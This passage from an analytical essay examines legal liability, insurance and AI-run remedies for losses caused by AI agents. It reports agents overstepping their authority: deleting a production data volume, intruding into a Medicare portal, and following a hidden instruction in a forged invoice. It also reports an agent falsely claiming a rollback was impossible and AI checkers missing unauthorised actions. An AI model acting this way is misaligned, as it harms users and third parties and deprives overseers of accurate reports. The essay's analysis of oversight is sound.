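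The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An older agent may also be covered after a major update, because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. But each of the 27 member states must write the Directive into its own law, and until a country does, victims there generally can't use it against a private company. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

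National differences could decide cases about AI. Finland will not allow the development risk defence. Finland and Sweden also propose to drop the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulties of proof. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), Reed Smith lawyers writing on a blog for defence lawyers, call this change "particularly concerning" and think it may encourage victims to sue in those countries, but a claimant facing a developer's technical staff might welcome it.

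In Germany, the debate was over who must disclose evidence and when. At a hearing reported in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Felix Methmann of the federation of consumer organizations asked for a right to evidence before a lawsuit begins. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for it, because he expected companies to disclose evidence early to deter hopeless claims. He said anyone refused evidence should sue at once. That is reasonable for someone with a serious injury, but a person who has lost $300 worth of files won't sue just to find out whether she has a case. Parliament did not grant Methmann's request, but it let courts order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and software providers. This could help when the operator is the defendant and the developer holds the records, although A&O Shearman notes that a third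 party's refusal does not create a presumption of defect.

### Claims based on fault

The Directive makes it easier to prove claims for lost data, such as photographs, but it leaves out purely financial losses. A European who loses $2,000 therefore has to rely on her contract or on national law, which usually requires her to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

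Under California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI is broad enough to cover agents, since it includes systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Assemblymember Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, described it as a guardrail to ensure accountability when AI causes harm (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

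AB 316 does not make anyone pay for an accident that nobody could have prevented. The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets defendants argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. A plaintiff suing for negligence must still show that the defendant failed to use ordinary care, an existing rule set out in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law firm Baker Botts calls the law's prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

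The word "used" makes AB 316 apply to the translator too. If she worked in California and her client sued her over the leaked contract, she could not defend herself by saying that the agent had attached it on its own. She could argue that the operator's software was partly at fault, but the operator probably holds the evidence she would need.

Air Canada tried a defence close to the one that AB 316 forbids. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. When Moffatt sued, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had provided. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an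 online forum for small claims, called this a remarkable submission because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one page against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

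The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned an operator's false statement, not an agent's action. Moffatt also had a screenshot, which most people do not think to take. Still, the tribunal's reasoning extends easily to actions. If a company must answer for what its chatbot tells a customer about refunds, it would be odd if it did not have to answer for a refund the chatbot wrongly cancelled.

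### Getting a payment back

A bank can often return money faster than a court can, but the rules depend on how the agent paid. Card networks allow a *chargeback*, in which the customer's bank takes the payment back from the seller's bank for reasons such as fraud, a duplicate charge, or goods that never arrived or did not match their description. If the agent had paid the printer twice by card, the translator could dispute the second charge.

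Chargebacks work less well for an agent's misjudgements. If she asks for a desk lamp and the agent buys a floor lamp, the shop has delivered what the agent ordered, and she gave the agent permission to use her card. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced systems for agent purchases in which the agent uses a token (a substitute card number) and the customer can set limits on what it buys. Records of those limits could settle some disputes. If she set a limit of $500 and the agent spent $900, she can show that it exceeded its authority. But the records would count against her if the agent spent $400 on the wrong thing, because they show that she authorized a purchase of that size.

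The forged invoice was paid by bank transfer, and her recourse for that depends more on her country. In the United States, the federal rules that limit a customer's liability for unauthorized electronic transfers cover only personal accounts, and she used a business account. Even with a personal account, the bank could argue that she authorized the transfer by giving the agent access.

In the UK, banks have had to refund most victims of payment fraud since October 2024, including very small businesses, up to £85,000 for domestic transfers. The bank may deduct £100, so a victim who lost £2,000 would have an *r* of 0.95 and would usually be paid within about a week. The scheme was designed for people tricked into paying a fraudster. A bank could argue that the forger deceived the agent, not the customer, or that letting an agent pay strangers' invoices was grossly negligent. If courts or regulators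 accepted either argument, her *r* could fall to almost zero, so she should ask her bank about this before connecting the account.

### Insurance

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. It helps when a liable firm could not otherwise pay, the judgment-proof problem discussed earlier, but not when the firm owes little or nothing. If an operator's terms validly limit its liability to $240, the translator can recover no more than $240 from the operator's $10 million policy.

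Some insurers have also been withdrawing cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest lets an insurer exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from a company's general liability policy. Such policies usually don't cover a customer's purely financial loss anyway, so the exclusion matters most to bystanders physically injured by an AI system. In Germany, AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns insurance brokers that the new product liability law may leave gaps in businesses' existing cover. Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies for exclusions and for cover of data loss, which the Directive adds to the harms they may have to pay for.

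Other insurers sell cover designed for AI, but with conditions. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools make mistakes. Armilla assesses the tool first, and the policy pays if performance later falls below the level expected from the assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. This insures against an agent getting worse, not against its normal rate of error. If an agent passes its assessment with a 98% success rate and then handles 1,000 batches of invoices at that rate, it fails on 20 of them. At $2,000 per failure, the loss is $40,000, and the policy pays nothing because the agent has performed as expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links its cover to an audit of the agent, which may do more to prevent failures than to compensate for them.

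The translator could also buy professional liability insurance. It covers claims by clients, so it might pay the client whose contract leaked. It would probably not repay the $2,000, because that is her own loss. She would have to check the policy for an AI exclusion and find out whether she must tell the insurer that she uses an agent.

### From a legal right to a payment

Users, operators and third parties have different rights and face different obstacles:

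| Who has lost money | Formal remedies | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| User | Contract claim, payment dispute, product liability for some harms | Caps, exclusions, and a claim too small to justify the effort |
| Operator | Claim against the developer, its own insurance | The developer's business terms, and proof that the model was at fault |
| Third party | Claim against the user, operator or developer, with no cap he has agreed to | Finding out about the harm, then proving who caused it |

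The third party may be in the worst position in practice, although on paper he is in the best because he never accepted anyone's terms. Suppose the client has a 20% chance of learning about the leak, a 50% chance of then proving who was responsible, and would recover 80% of his loss if he did. His *r* is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, before legal fees. The liability cap on the $20 plan limits a user's *r* to about the same value, but she at least knows that she has lost $2,000.

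It is hard for anyone except the companies that keep the logs to prove what an agent did. Without the logs, a user may not be able to show whether the agent misread an invoice, followed a hidden instruction in it, or did what she had carelessly told it to do. The Directive's disclosure rules help with this, but not for the financial losses that agents seem most likely to cause. A user can strengthen her case with little effort by saving her instructions and any records the agent produces.

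Delay also reduces the value of a remedy. Moffatt won C$812 about 15 months after buying his ticket. A small business that lost its working capital to a forger might have closed by then.

None of these texts shows how often people recover compensation. Arbitration is private, most legal disputes settle, and many people never file a claim. The European Parliament and Council require member states to publish final product liability judgments from appeal courts and the highest courts, but not from lower courts, so ordinary cases will remain hard to count. The Commission's first review is due around the end of 2030.

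A user may recover more or less than the texts suggest. A company may pay more than it owes to protect its reputation, as Replit did when it offered Jason Lemkin a refund. But Lemkin had a large audience, and a customer without one might get only a link to the terms of service. To estimate *r* properly, a researcher would need to know how many customers reported losses to an operator, how much they lost and how much they got back. An operator could publish those figures if it wanted users to believe its refund promise.

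### Should the developer or the operator pay?

The European Parliament and Council argue for developer liability in the Directive's recitals. They regard liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. Manufacturers know far more than victims about how a product works, and software makers keep control of a product after selling it because they can update it. This reasoning applies well to AI models. If a model accepts forged invoices as genuine, neither the translator nor a small operator can retrain it, but the developer can, and the improvement protects every customer.

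Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues for placing responsibility closer to the agent's use. He applies the Downstream Principle from his earlier work, under which whoever receives an offer is responsible for accepting it. A language model only returns text, which may recommend using a tool, and the software around the model can carry out the recommendation or ignore it. Burgess therefore gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for what the agent does, and the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the whole system. He allows that negligence elsewhere in the chain could shift the blame.

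The operator controls much that the developer can't see, such as which accounts the agent can reach, how much it can spend and whether anyone can reverse its actions. But the ability to refuse is a poor guide to who should pay. The developer could have refused to sell the model to that operator, so by the same reasoning it is responsible too. The ability to refuse also doesn't help someone who can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Burgess himself observes that people often accept terms and conditions with "half a thought", which makes their acceptance a weak basis for moving all the risk to them.

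Liability should depend on who can prevent or repair the harm at the lowest cost, which varies with the failure. Suppose 10,000 operators each expect to lose $500 a year to an agent's mistakes. The developer could halve the failure rate for $1 million, saving operators $2.5 million a year in total. No single operator would pay $1 million to save $250. But each operator could also spend $100 on a recovery window that would save it $400 a year, and the developer could not install one in 10,000 different systems. Making only one side liable would therefore leave the other with little reason to do its part, whether that is improving the model or adding the window.

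Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and Crane himself all contributed to the PocketOS deletion, so making only one of them pay would leave the other three with too little reason to change.

For the harms it covers, the Directive lets a victim recover the full amount from any of the companies liable for the same damage, and the company that pays can then seek a share from the others. This is sensible because the victim doesn't have to work out whose mistake mattered most, and she is protected if one company has gone bankrupt. A small software firm, however, can have the company that builds its software into a product waive the right to reclaim money from it. This helps small firms enter the market but weakens their incentive to be careful.

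A developer that has to compensate a third party has little reason to make its agent safer if an indemnity lets it recover the whole sum from a user who can pay. Article 15 protects the injured person but does not clearly stop the developer from passing the cost to someone else. A better rule would let the developer recover only the part of the loss caused by the user's own carelessness. The translator might then owe something for giving an email agent access to her confidential contracts, but she would not have to pay for the model's failure to recognize which client it was writing to.

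## Recourse that is itself carried out by AI

When the translator asks the operator to refund the $2,000 she lost to a forger, an AI system may read her claim and decide it. Other AI systems may be used to detect a harmful action, work out how it happened or reverse it. She then depends on AI a second time, and the remedy may fail for the same reason the agent did.

Suppose a user could lose $2,000 by relying on an AI agent, and the operator promises to refund 90% of any loss. If trust means reliance without recourse, she trusts the agent with only $200, because the refund covers the other $1,800. But if an AI system handles refunds and nobody hears complaints about its decisions, she has no recourse against a wrong refusal, so she trusts that system with the $1,800. If she can take the operator to a small claims court, a refusal isn't final, and she trusts the refund system with less.

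If another AI system checks the refunds, the same question of trust applies to the checker. *Trust, Accountability and AI Coding Swarms*, a jedi.be blog post about code that AI agents write and no person reads, calls this an infinite regress. It cites Burgess's view that trust isn't transitive and concludes that checks have to depend on something outside the model, such as a program that tests code by fixed rules.

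The regress would do little harm if the layers failed independently. If each AI layer corrects 90% of the failures that reach it, one layer leaves 10% uncorrected, two leave 1% and three leave 0.1%. But if all the layers miss the same fifth of the agent's failures, and each still corrects 90% of the rest that reach it, one layer corrects 72% of all failures, two correct 79.2%, and no number of layers corrects more than 80%. The value of AI recourse therefore depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the agent.

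### How well a remedy works after a failure

The recovery share *r* in the threshold formula must be the share a user can expect to recover *given that the agent has failed*, because she needs recourse only then. A remedy's overall success rate can be much higher than this.

Suppose the operator's refund system decides 100 claims. In 80, the agent paid a genuine invoice and the customer is mistaken, and the system correctly rejects them all. In the other 20, the agent paid a forger. The system refunds ten of these customers in full but refuses the other ten, because it runs on the same model as the agent and also accepts those forgeries as genuine. The operator can truthfully advertise that the system decides 90% of claims correctly, but rejecting every claim would have been correct 80% of the time, and a customer whose agent paid a forger has only a 50% chance of a refund.

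If *W* means that the remedy works and *F* that the agent has failed, the correction is

*r* = P(*W* | *F*), not P(*W*).

In the example with a $50 gain and a $2,000 loss, the correction lowers *r* from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises the reliability the translator needs from 80% to 95.2%. If her agent handles 90% of batches correctly, she would expect to gain $25 a batch based on the advertised *r* of 0.9, but she would lose an average of $55.

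To recover anything, she needs someone or something to notice the harm, establish what happened, decide the claim and repair the damage. Her *r* is the product of the chances that each stage succeeds, given that the agent has failed and the earlier stages have worked. If each chance is 90%, *r* is about 0.66. Failures that overlap *between* these stages are less of a problem, because if all four stages would fail in the same tenth of cases, *r* is still 0.9.

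### Noticing an error

An AI system that checks an agent's work can easily miss a mistake it would have made itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | Added if both models come from one company |
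|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% | 6.6 points |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% | 2.2 points |

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An operator that upgrades both its agent and its checker should therefore see fewer errors, but the checker may miss a larger share of those that remain.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the other models. Each model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

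These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not estimates of 1 − *r*. The translator needs to know how often the checker is wrong when her agent is. Two mistaken models can also disagree on a multiple-choice question, which would at least alert someone to a problem. But if both are wrong about whether an invoice is forged, they must give the same answer.

Checking actions is also difficult. Anthropic has found that AI reviewers standing in for human approval still miss some unauthorised actions.

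### Is an agent's confession evidence?

Crane wrote in the title of his post about the PocketOS deletion that the agent had confessed in writing. A person's confession is credible partly because she remembers what she did and has something to lose by admitting it. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, and it may produce its account afterwards to fit the records available to it and the question it was asked. The PocketOS agent did delete the volume, but the missing data and Railway's account established that without the confession. A confession could add the reason for the deletion, which is much harder to check.

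An agent's statement is evidence only to the extent that the agent would have said something different if the facts had been different. Suppose a file has disappeared, and the agent and a faulty script are equally likely to have deleted it. If the agent would accept the blame 95% of the time when it was responsible and 60% of the time when it wasn't, its confession raises the probability that it deleted the file from 50% to 61%. A log entry that would appear 95% of the time if the agent had deleted the file, and 1% of the time otherwise, would raise that probability to 99%.

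An agent's account can also be plainly wrong, as when Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin in 2025 that a rollback was impossible.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, distinguishes language that helps someone understand what happened from language that gets them to approve it. An agent might report, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version." This could be a true account or a gloss that heads off further questions, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone. He cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and others in which people judged better when they had a source they could check.

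Lumbroso's remedy is to record, with each important decision, what would have led the agent to decide differently. If the PocketOS agent claimed that it would have stopped had it known the volume held live data, engineers could run the agent again on a disposable copy with the volume clearly labelled. If it deleted the volume again, they could reject the explanation. They wouldn't need to know what went on inside the model, because the test concerns only what the agent does. There is still little evidence for the method. Lumbroso illustrates it mostly with his own projects, and acknowledges that a skilled person with a good model might have done as well without it.

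### Deciding the claim

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, opened an "AI arbitrator" to real cases in November 2025. The association restricts it to construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it and submit their whole case in writing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the procedure. The system, which the association trained on more than 1,500 past awards, summarizes the case, and both sides point out any mistakes in the summary. A human arbitrator considers it along with their comments. The system then drafts a legal analysis and an award, which the human revises if necessary and issues.

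The parties know their own case, so they are well placed to notice if the system misreads a document. But they comment before the system drafts its legal analysis, so the human arbitrator has to catch any mistakes in the analysis.

Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association considers the tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts. Many disputes about agents might still be suitable, since their evidence is mostly logs and messages. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association expects to extend the tool to consumer disputes, so the tool could eventually handle a claim like the translator's.

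The tool's accuracy is unknown. As of March 2026 it had not issued an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so it had no record in real disputes.

Tests of legal knowledge are a rough substitute for real disputes, where someone also has to establish the facts before applying the law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the best model answered 90.5% of its multiple-choice questions correctly. A majority vote among 15 models did worse, at 84.3%, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given. An appeal to a panel of other AI models could therefore replace a correct decision with a mistake that many of them share.

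A human decision-maker who relies on AI can bring the same errors into a case. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in a dispute between a care provider and a health authority over an estimated $1,225,000 in back payments. The arbitrator had dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the provider's side had missed a deadline. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that an AI tool had invented every legal citation in his award.

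The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award because the arbitrator had delegated part of a decision the parties had entrusted to him, not because of the result he reached. It found that enforcing the deadline was not contrary to public policy, and Quebec courts cannot overturn an award just because its legal reasoning is weak. The court emphasized that people often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. This is also a good argument for caution about the association's tool, since an arbitrator who revises a finished draft may never test his own reasoning this way.

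The invented citations also revealed that the arbitrator had used the tool. If it had cited real cases, the parties might never have found out. As models make fewer such errors, improper delegation will become harder to detect.

### Do AI judges favour their own?

An AI judge may also prefer arguments written by a model like itself. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that all of them favoured their own output to some extent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, cites research that found judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. It also cites attempts to allow for the possibility that the favoured answers were better.

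Other results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a third was 2.8% harsher on smaller models from its own family. If a bias of 3.8 percentage points carried over to refund decisions, someone claiming $2,000 would lose $76 on average. The fall in *r* from 0.9 to 0.5 in the earlier example would cost her $800, so shared errors look like the more serious problem.

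*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that AI judges had no detectable preference for text from their own model, but shared a preference for model-written text in general. This could put the translator at a disadvantage if she wrote her own complaint and the operator had an AI write its reply. Using a judge from another company wouldn't help her, though having an AI draft her complaint might.

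### Repairing the damage

Automated rollback is safest when it requires no judgment. The rollback that saved Lemkin's data restored an earlier state of the database by a fixed procedure, and a person decided to start it. Software can also start a rollback, as when engineers release a new version of a website to a few users and have a program withdraw it if the number of errors rises. Because the program measures what happened, it can catch faulty code that would look correct to an AI reviewer. But it reacts only to what it measures, so it would miss a leaked contract, which doesn't increase the number of errors.

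More selective repairs need judgment. If an agent has corrupted 40 customer records, an AI system could repair only those and keep the good work done since, but it would have to work out which records were wrong and how to correct them. If it uses the same model as the agent, it may miss the errors.

A repair can also cause new damage. The PocketOS agent, for example, was trying to fix a login problem. If a repair restores a share *s* of the original loss *L* but has a probability *b* of causing a further loss *M*, then

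*r* = *s* − *b* × *M* / *L*.

If a repair restores 90% of a $2,000 loss but has a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, *r* is 0.65. If that chance were 4%, *r* would be negative, and the user would do better to leave the damage alone. A system that repairs customer records should therefore not be able to delete the database that holds them.

### The case for AI recourse

AI can make it worthwhile to bring a claim that would otherwise cost too much. Suppose the translator has a 50% chance of winning $2,000, but the claim would cost her $1,100 in fees and time. She would lose $100 on average, so she doesn't bring it and her *r* is zero. The National Law Review reports that the association's early tests suggest savings of about 35% to 45%. If costs fell by 40%, to $660, the claim would be worth $340 on average and *r* would be 0.17. Even if the AI system were less accurate and her chance of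 winning fell to 45%, *r* would be 0.12, so she would still be better off than with a more accurate process she can't afford.

Speed matters too, though the size of the saving is uncertain. Quinn Emanuel reports the association's claim as a 20–25% saving in time, whereas Bloomberg Government reports a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, which is closer to half. Neither saving would have helped the translator catch the forger, who emptied the account the same day, but an automated system that froze a suspicious payment within seconds might have. A mistaken freeze usually does less harm than a mistaken refusal of a refund, because the bank can release the payment, so it makes sense to let AI freeze payments on its own before letting it decide claims.

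AI may also apply rules more consistently than people do. If 1,000 customers lose money to the same forgery and human staff decide 90% of claims correctly, about 100 of them will be wrongly refused refunds by chance. A consistent system would refund either all of them or none. If it refuses them all, the harm is greater, but the pattern is easier to spot, and an operator that agrees to reopen the decisions can correct them all at once.

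The Quebec Superior Court raised the opposite worry, that programs are too rigid for decisions that require discretion. That worry applies more to older software than to language models, which can take unusual circumstances into account. But language models may give different answers to the same question, so an operator that wants consistency has to test for it.

### Making the remedy independent

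Using a model from a different provider is the simplest safeguard, but the evidence suggests it helps only a little. In the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues found that the rate at which two models agreed on a wrong answer was about 7 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, and about 8 points higher if they had the same architecture. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither company nor architecture still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance.

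Checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment should be more independent. A short program can compare the bank details on an invoice with those the supplier used last time, and it will flag a changed account number however convincing the invoice looks. jedi.be recommends such tools for code and reports that they have brought real improvement, but gives no figures. These tools can check only what someone has written a rule for.

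Preserved logs have worked better. OpenAI discovered its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal weeks later by reviewing records of past runs. Like backups, the logs need to be stored where the agent can't alter them. It would also help if someone other than the operator held a copy, because the operator may owe money if the logs show its agent was at fault.

Human appeal can make up for much of what an AI system misses, provided people use it. Let *r*<sub>AI</sub> be the chance that the AI system grants a valid claim, *a* the chance that a wrongly refused customer appeals, and *h* the chance that a person then corrects the mistake. With full refunds,

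*r* = *r*<sub>AI</sub> + (1 − *r*<sub>AI</sub>) × *a* × *h*.

If the system grants half of valid claims and human reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes they see, *r* is 0.62 when 30% of refused customers appeal and 0.82 when 80% do. This increase lowers the translator's required reliability from 93.8% to 87.8%. An operator can therefore raise *r* considerably by making appeals free and easy to find.

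The person hearing the appeal has to start from the original documents, because someone who reads only the AI's summary may repeat its mistakes. Someone who just clicks to confirm the AI's decision may do no better than the testers who blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Court cases show that human appeal can work, but slowly and within narrow limits. A human tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. In Quebec, a judge ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). That order came 19 months after the care provider's side asked for arbitration, and the claim still had to start again.

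American courts offer less recourse. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that they generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court dismissed his petition in December 2025 without ruling on the accusation, partly because the amount at stake was below the $75,000 needed for the court to hear the case. People with small claims, who have the most to gain from cheap AI arbitration, may therefore have the least chance of getting its mistakes corrected.

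A user should also find out before filing whether the decision will bind her. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for its AI arbitrator record a fault, since corrected, that made filings default to a binding award. Someone who wanted only a non-binding opinion could have given up her right to a fresh hearing without noticing.

California has gone further by requiring a human to make the decision. From January 2027, arbitrators there may not delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, as Mayer Brown reports in *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill, according to the California State Assembly. The association says in a fact sheet that its AI arbitrator does not decide cases on its own (American Arbitration Association (2025)), but Mayer Brown thinks it is still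 unclear whether human review of an AI draft will satisfy courts and legislatures. The rule applies to arbitrators, so it would not stop an operator from letting AI decide its customers' refund claims.

An operator can test its safeguards on failures it already knows about. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each AI judge against known correct answers for the model it is judging. For a refund system, the operator could collect 100 forged invoices that its own agent had accepted, submit a claim for each and count the refunds. If it used forgeries that the agent had caught instead, it would probably overstate *r*.
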